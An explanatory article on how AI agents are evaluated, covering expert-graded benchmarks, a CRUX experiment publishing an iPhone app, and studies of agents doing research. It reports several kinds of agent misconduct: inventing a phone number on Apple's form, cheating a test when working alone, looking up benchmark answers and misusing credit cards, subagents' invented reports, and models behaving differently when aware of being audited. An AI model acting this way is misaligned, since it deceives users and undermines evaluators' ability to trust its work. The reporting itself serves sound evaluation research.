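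An agent can also pass the 80% threshold without completing a required action. If that action is worth 15% of the grade, an agent that does everything else perfectly scores 85%. It could write an excellent meeting brief, never save the meeting to the calendar, and still pass, unless that task's grader made the calendar entry compulsory.

The rankings also warrant some caution. Li and colleagues chose their 105 tasks from 157 candidates partly to preserve a particular order among the best models in a pilot. This makes it easier to tell models apart, but it builds some of the expected ranking into the test.

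Other testers redesign the task so that a program can grade all of it. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), researchers from Berkeley describe a benchmark of 1,500 professional tasks. If many numerical answers are acceptable, experts set a range. If the agent has to plan the path of a cutting tool, a program checks that the tool hits nothing and that the finished part has the right shape. Judging an original video game would be much harder, so the agent has to reproduce an existing one, and a program compares the two frame by frame. This makes the grade more reliable, but it doesn't test whether the agent can come up with a game that people want to play. In June 2026, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average.

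### Comparing agents with professionals

Comparing pieces of work means graders don't have to list everything that makes work good. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to supply tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and journalism, in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task includes a request, a professional's finished work and usually some reference files. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

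For these 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation received the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

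Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest rate of any model. The rate was about 39% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. None of these models is current, so the figures are more useful for understanding the method than for judging today's agents.

A *win rate* like this measures how often experts preferred the agent's work, sometimes with ties included. It doesn't measure how many answers were correct, or mean that the agent can do 47.6% of a professional's job, because the tasks leave out conversations with colleagues, specialised software and much of the work of deciding what to do. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and appearance, and GPT-5 for accuracy. An expert may be right to prefer a clear slide deck, but presentation can also outweigh a less visible error.

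Work that lost to the professional's was often still usable. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and rated about 29% unfit for use, including 3% that would be catastrophic in practice, such as a wrong diagnosis. They thought GPT-5's work was better in 23% of cases. Most of the others were usable but weaker than the professional's. If the sample is typical and all of GPT-5's wins were usable, about 18% of its work was unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29), and just under 2% would have been catastrophic. For some employers, that 2% would matter more than the win rate.

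### Whether the agent saves time

Someone has to check the agent's work before using it. If M is the time the agent takes, R the time to review its work, H the time a professional needs to do the task alone and w the win rate, then trying the agent once and redoing any work that loses takes on average

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

In GDPval, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves (H) and 109 minutes to review a model's output (R). GPT-5 took about 4 minutes (M), and the professional would have to redo 61% of the tasks, so the average total was 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional, but using it saved only 11% of the professional's time. With GPT-4o, the total was longer than the 404 minutes the professional would have needed alone. A model saves time only if its win rate is above roughly R / H, or 27%.

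This calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that the professional starts again after every loss, since many losing deliverables need only small repairs. It also optimistically assumes that the review finds every mistake and, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors.

### When experts disagree

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts, H₁ and H₂, on the same work,

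agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Experts agreed 71% of the time on average. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that nobody records a tie and that each expert independently picks the right answer with probability a. Then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

and a is about 0.82. An agent whose work was better on every single task would then win only 82% of comparisons.

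Under those assumptions, an agent that produced worse work on every task would still win 18% of the time, but GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Experts evidently agree more often when one piece is clearly worse, and disagree most when the two are close in quality. Disagreement therefore becomes a bigger problem as agents improve.

Extra votes help with only some disagreements. If there is a right answer and each of three experts independently finds it 82% of the time, the majority will be right about 91% of the time. But one marketing director may want four slides and another twenty. Asking more directors would show how opinion is divided, but the agent's user couldn't learn from an average of their votes which kind of deck a particular boss wants.

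OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5 to save the experts' time. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. Under the same simple assumptions, it would pick the right answer about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. It agreed with experts less on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

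Average agreement can also make an automatic grader look better than it is. Ignoring ties, experts preferred the professional's work to GPT-4o's in about 87% of comparisons, so a program that always chose the professional's work would agree with them that often without reading anything. A company choosing between two strong agents should check the grader on work from strong agents.

### Would a client accept it?

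Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, applied a different standard to 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. For most of the projects, freelancers sold the researchers a past job, with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Three evaluators then compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work.

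The researchers had first tried detailed rubrics but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The weak café report had a similar problem. An ugly logo could meet every requirement in a rubric that asked for the company's name, two colours and a transparent background.

The top-scoring agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. GPT-5 did so on 1.7%, or about four, a difference too small to rank the two. These results date from October 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since, so they don't show what agents can do now. They do allow a comparison with GDPval, because both tests included GPT-5.

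| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Graders' question | Which work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this? |
| Average time to grade | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Agreement between graders | 71% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5's result | About 39% | 1.7% |

The freelance projects themselves are a more likely explanation for the gap between 39% and 1.7% than the different questions. They take much longer than GDPval's tasks, and many involve video, sound or three-dimensional models instead of documents. Even within GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer. The client standard is, if anything, more lenient on quality, because work slightly worse than the freelancer's can still be acceptable but would lose in GDPval, so the different questions probably don't explain the gap. GPT-5 also ran in different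 harnesses in the two tests, which may account for a little of it.

Most of the failures on the freelance projects were easy to see. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or empty files in 17.6%, and some work had more than one of these problems. Typical failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house that changed its appearance from one picture to the next. Agents did better at editing audio, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

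The 94.4% agreement therefore doesn't show that evaluators can judge close cases better than GDPval's experts. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of it. When evaluators compared two agents' work and could call it a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

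Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index lets the agent talk to the client. GDPval's requests contain nearly everything the agent needs, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length and GPT-5 had to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on conversation with the client. In ordinary freelance work, a client who receives only eight seconds of a longer video can ask for the rest, and a designer who isn't sure what the client wants can send a sketch before starting.

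## An agent publishes an iPhone app: evaluation in the open world

In early 2026, researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent could succeed only if Apple, which the researchers did not control, accepted the app. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) reports the result. The experiment was the first from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that aims to run long, realistic tests of agents regularly.

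### The task and the rules

The researchers were more interested in the work of publishing the app than in the app itself. A developer has to obtain certificates that identify who made the app, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance forms and deal with any objections from Apple's reviewers.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, one of the general-purpose harnesses in the ShellBench comparison. It ran on a virtual Mac, isolated from the researchers' machines, where it could see the screen, click on things and run commands with administrator rights. It also had Gmail, Apple developer and GitHub accounts. Apple's rules require a person to set up the developer account and to start the public release. The agent had to do everything else, though it could ask the team for help, and the team checked on it once a day.

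The experiment would succeed if the app was published. As a second measure, the researchers counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable help from help that a better agent wouldn't have needed. They told the agent that needless requests would count against it, but that it could hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, without penalty.

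The team first did two dry runs, which exposed faults in the setup that it could fix before the real attempt. The dry runs stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue. During them, some commands froze because the Mac was waiting for someone to grant permission. The agent took a screenshot, found the button and clicked "Allow". Preparing the computer, the accounts and the logging took about eight hours of the team's time and $50 in model use.

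### Forty-five minutes of work and ten days of waiting

In the real run, the agent needed about 45 minutes and $25 to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

The whole run cost about $991, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes, or nearly 2,900 times over ten days. OpenClaw's normal interval of 30 minutes would have meant a sixth as many checks. Partway through, without being told to, the agent began handing the checks to subagents that didn't load its whole history, and it kept shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the higher rate would have cost about $8,400.

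People stepped in five times. They restarted OpenClaw once after a crash, gave the approval that Apple's rules required before release, and dealt with Apple's security dialogs, which are designed to ignore simulated clicks. The researchers count only one intervention against the agent. It had lost track of the login details they had given it for the developer account, and a team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found a saved access key in a hidden folder and went back to monitoring without logging in.

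Kapoor and colleagues call this a memory problem rather than a capability gap, because the agent could use the key once it had found it. The distinction helps a developer decide what to fix, but it matters less to a customer, who would expect anyone doing a ten-day job to remember where the password is.

In another mistake that nobody noticed at the time, the agent filled in Apple's form with an invented phone number from a range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors.

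### What a pass or a fail would have recorded

This run passes by the main criterion, but that result leaves out the phone number, the broken switch and the cost of waiting. A stricter criterion, publication without any human help, would fail every agent, because Apple requires a person at two points. A benchmark designer would probably avoid this problem by building an imitation App Store that approves apps at once, but that would remove the security dialogs and the ten-day wait during which the agent lost its login details.

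The invented phone number resembles the corrupt successes in customer service, since the agent reached the right end state after giving somebody false information. It also shows a weakness in counting interventions. The agent asked for help with the login details but not with the phone number, and asking again might have counted as a second avoidable request. In an essay version of the paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agent may have made up the number because it knew it was being evaluated. If so, counting interventions encouraged the agent to give a false answer, and its count was better because it did.

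Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run gives no evidence about how the agent would handle a rejection, which for many developers is the hard part of publishing an app.

### Why benchmarks can score too high and too low

CRUX rests on the argument that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. They can overstate it because a task specified precisely enough to grade automatically can also be optimised for. A company can train a model on thousands of similar tasks, rewarding it whenever its work passes the grader. The model may then do very well on those kinds of tasks without getting better at work that is less precisely specified. Some of the software that runs benchmarks is already used for training too. Test questions also leak into training data, and closed test environments leave out many of the complications of real work.

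Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent that can book a flight will fail if a CAPTCHA stops it on the first page. Small budgets have a similar effect, but large ones add up quickly. The app run cost about $1,000, so 300 tasks on that scale would cost $300,000 per agent. Benchmarks also usually report average performance, while a regulator or an app store may need to know what an agent can do at its best, with a large budget and a person to clear incidental obstacles, because what works today only under favourable conditions may soon work widely.

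The argument about optimisation shows that a score can become misleading, but not that any particular score has. It also applies to CRUX's own task, because the success criterion (whether the app is in the App Store) is precise and a company could train agents on most of the steps needed to meet it. The experiment avoided this problem mainly because few people had yet optimised for its task.

Generous budgets and human help correct scores that are too low, but they also make it easier to overstate what an agent would do alone. Reading the run closely is the main protection against that.

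### Five levels and five criteria

Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluations on a rough scale, from cheap and automatic to slow and laborious.

| Level | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | MMLU, GPQA | People rarely ask a model multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard | Anything longer than a short exchange |
| Agent tasks graded by outcome | SWE-bench, WebArena | How the agent got there, and whether maintainers would accept its code |
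| Agent tasks with log analysis | METR's time-horizon tests | Events outside a closed environment with preset tasks |
| Open-world evaluation | The iPhone app | Repeatability and a common standard |

The same tasks can sit at different levels depending on who or what grades them. OpenAI designed GDPval for expert graders, which brings it close to the last row, but many published scores come from GDPval-AA, a version that a language model grades.

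Five criteria distinguish an open-world evaluation. It takes place in a real setting, involves work that would take a person days or weeks, consists of one task or a few, lets people step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle, and relies mainly on a close reading of what the agent did. No single criterion is decisive. Claude's attempts to play the video game Pokémon, for example, count as open-world even though they took place in a closed environment. The app experiment clearly meets four of the criteria but is a weaker example of long work, because the agent was busy for 45 minutes and then mostly waited.

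### One success in one attempt

The calculation for the refund workflow's 200 passing tests also applies to whole runs. If an agent succeeds in all n independent attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all successful | Success rates ruled out | Cost at about $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | $1,000 |
| 5 | Below 55% | $5,000 |
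| 10 | Below 74% | $10,000 |
| 59 | Below 95% | $59,000 |

The single app run is therefore compatible with an agent that nearly always succeeds and with one that fails nine times out of ten. A company that wants to rely on the agent needs to know which it has, but can't learn that from this experiment.

For Apple, one success is more informative. Suppose only one attempt in 20 worked. If each attempt cost $25 to build and submit, a spammer would pay about $500 per published app, plus the cost of monitoring and whatever Apple charges. The eight hours of setup would be needed only once. This is why the researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published. The estimate assumes that Apple wouldn't block an account after several bad submissions, though it presumably would.

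Running each agent once is also a poor way to compare two agents. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 50%, they will get the same result half the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). In another 10% of cases, only the worse agent will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models.

Benchmarks are much better value for that purpose. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, by Kapoor and colleagues, reports 21,730 runs for about $40,000, less than $2 each. The same money would pay for about 40 attempts to publish an app in the App Store.

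### Who did the work, and what was already online

Human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. In the CRUX run, the researchers blamed the crash on the OpenClaw harness and not on the agent, which they call a judgement call. Someone buying the model and harness together might count the crash as the agent's failure. The researchers recorded each intervention, so readers can decide for themselves which ones to count against the agent.

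Human help can matter far more than it did here. In an earlier experiment that Kapoor and colleagues survey, Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a small language-model-style network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents cheated the test when working alone. Claude Code succeeded with human guidance, and its network could carry out computations it had not seen in training. Reporting only the final network would credit the agent with work it could not do unaided.

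An agent with internet access that solves a hard task may be good at such tasks, or it may have found somebody else's solution. Repeating the test a year later wouldn't settle whether agents have improved, because more solutions will be online by then. CRUX adds to this problem by publishing its logs. Outsiders need the logs to check the researchers' account, but a future agent with a web browser could use them as instructions for getting an app through Apple's review.

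### Logs too long to read

A long run can produce hundreds of millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take one person 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

Researchers therefore use language models to search the logs for suspicious parts, then read those parts themselves. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* study, which had 2.5 billion tokens of logs, this method exposed agents that looked up the benchmark online and others that misused credit cards while booking flights. Such searches tend to find the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to describe. The CRUX team expects that it has missed things in its own logs.

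A review afterwards may also catch mistakes too late. In AI Village, a long-running project that gives several agents their own computers and shared goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. CRUX's researchers found the invented phone number only in a review after the form had gone to Apple. They now recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag problems as they happen. The second agent would need testing too, since people soon ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

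### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an agent on a task with no fixed end. From June 2025, the agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks, managing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it made substantial losses because it planned poorly, held false beliefs and gave excessive discounts.

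Anthropic then used newer models and expanded to more locations, and the business made a profit each week. But staff at the *Wall Street Journal*, whom Anthropic had invited to try to break the system, still talked the agent into giving its stock away. The agent did well on weekly profit and badly on resistance to manipulation, both reasonable measures of a shopkeeper. A test with cooperative simulated customers would probably have shown only the improvement.

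Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna has to choose the products, design the brand, hire human employees and make a profit. These decisions affect one another, so it would be hard to tell which ones were good even from a clear profit or loss.

### A compiler that divided its readers

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had written a *compiler*, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler compiled programs written in C, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), and passed 99% of a demanding set of existing compiler tests.

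Some readers saw the compiler as months of expert work done in days. Others pointed out that the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from the standard compiler, GCC, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. One of the first public complaints was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the short program that beginners write first.

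Kapoor and colleagues argue that much of the dispute came from not saying in advance what the project was meant to measure. The compiler is impressive evidence that agents can work productively for days on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can write software people should use. Both sides could accept all the facts about the compiler and still disagree, because they were answering different questions.

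Even with a clear aim, readers would still have had to decide how much a human-made test suite contributed, and whether an agent that can't safely extend its own code has mastered the task. But stating the aim beforehand stops people from choosing the standard after seeing the result. CRUX set publication as its standard before the run, so the broken sound switch doesn't turn its success into a failure.

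### The second CRUX round: two research papers

For its next experiment, the CRUX team chose a task without a clear end state. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was given before. The agents couldn't look up the answers, because the papers weren't online. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference. The CRUX team calls this a *shadow evaluation*.

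Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither agent did. The original authors found the agents' early ideas sensible and similar to their own first attempts.

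The agents went wrong when they hit the first setback with those ideas. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and concluded from its failed detectors that no good detector of that kind existed. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents had tested their ideas mainly on artificial or hand-picked data.

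The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Their papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

The AI reviewers may look like good judges here, but both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

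### What two failures can show

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Their median estimate was 30%. If the true chance was 30% and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7²). With 95% confidence, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The grades alone are therefore weak evidence that agents can't do this kind of research.

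The logs show the same mistakes in both runs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs. The team found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results in the final papers, although the main agents had to correct five false or invented reports from their subagents. The team also repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a better, real-world dataset, but again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new.

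That repeat matters because a fault in OpenClaw forced the main runs to restart their sessions, 14 times in one and five times in the other. Each restart lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts affected the outcome, since the papers from the two runs were about equally poor. But both main runs had restarts, so the Codex run is more convincing evidence that the restarts weren't to blame.

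Other features of the design could have lowered the grades. The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Several members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could affect how they read the logs. They disclose this, and some of their co-authors attribute the failures to faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early idea rather than a lack of creativity.

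The model in the main runs is no longer among the newest, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. The team plans to repeat the test with more papers and newer models. Unlike the single success with the app, a failure under one setup doesn't rule out that a better model, a better harness or another attempt would have worked.

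### Agents that know they are being tested

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes the work is real. The CRUX researchers told their agents that they were being evaluated. They thought hiding this was becoming impractical, partly because future agents could read about CRUX online. They also argued that knowing about the evaluation matters less in a test of ability, because an agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the reason for the task.

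That is a good argument about successes but a weaker one about failures, since an agent could try less hard in a test. It also doesn't cover conduct. The announcement could change, for example, whether an agent invents a phone number when nobody is counting its requests for help.

Newer models often notice, without being told, that they are being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's internal investigations, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the most aware of their own situation among the company's recent models.

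According to cheema, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour tried to distinguish noticing a test from acting on it. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about what the awareness changed, or by how much. The model would behave better in the audit than in real use if awareness made it more careful, but it could behave worse if it treated the consequences as imaginary.

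The direct way to find out is to give an agent the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the results. This is practical for short tasks, but long ones are too expensive to run enough times. Detecting a ten-point drop from 80% takes about 290 runs of each version, as in the Claude Code example, and at $1,000 a run that would cost more than half a million dollars.

### Tasks longer than the test suite

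METR tries to keep the advantages of a benchmark while measuring longer work. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR times people on a range of tasks, runs agents on the same ones and fits a curve of roughly this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The method works best when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than h. Once an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, h is longer than any task in the suite and has to be extrapolated from the curve.

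Suppose the five longest tasks in a suite each take a person 16 hours, and an agent completes four of them. With b = 1, its time horizon is 64 hours. Completing one fewer task would lower that by 40 hours, to 24. The assumed shape of the curve affects the estimate even more.

| Value of b | Time horizon if the agent completes four of the five |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 hours |
| 1 | 64 hours |
| 0.5 | 256 hours |

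The shorter tasks normally help to estimate b, but they add little if the agent completes nearly all of them. A reader who sees "64 hours" on a graph may not realise that no task was longer than 16 hours.

METR can add longer tasks, and it released an updated version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. But someone has to find out how long each new task takes a person. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take five person-years of skilled work, and agents might improve a great deal before it was finished. Estimating the times takes less work, but any error in the estimates causes an error in the time horizon.

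Grading is the other obstacle. Long software tasks are easiest to grade when the agent has to reproduce something that already exists. The C compiler had existing tests, and so did vinext, an imitation of the web-development toolkit Next.js. An engineer at Cloudflare built vinext with Claude in about a week for $1,100. It covered 94% of Next.js's functions, but other programmers later found security problems and gave much of the credit to tests and software that people had already written. An agent that spends a month on a new product has no original to match, and there may be nobody who has done the same job and can say how long it should take.
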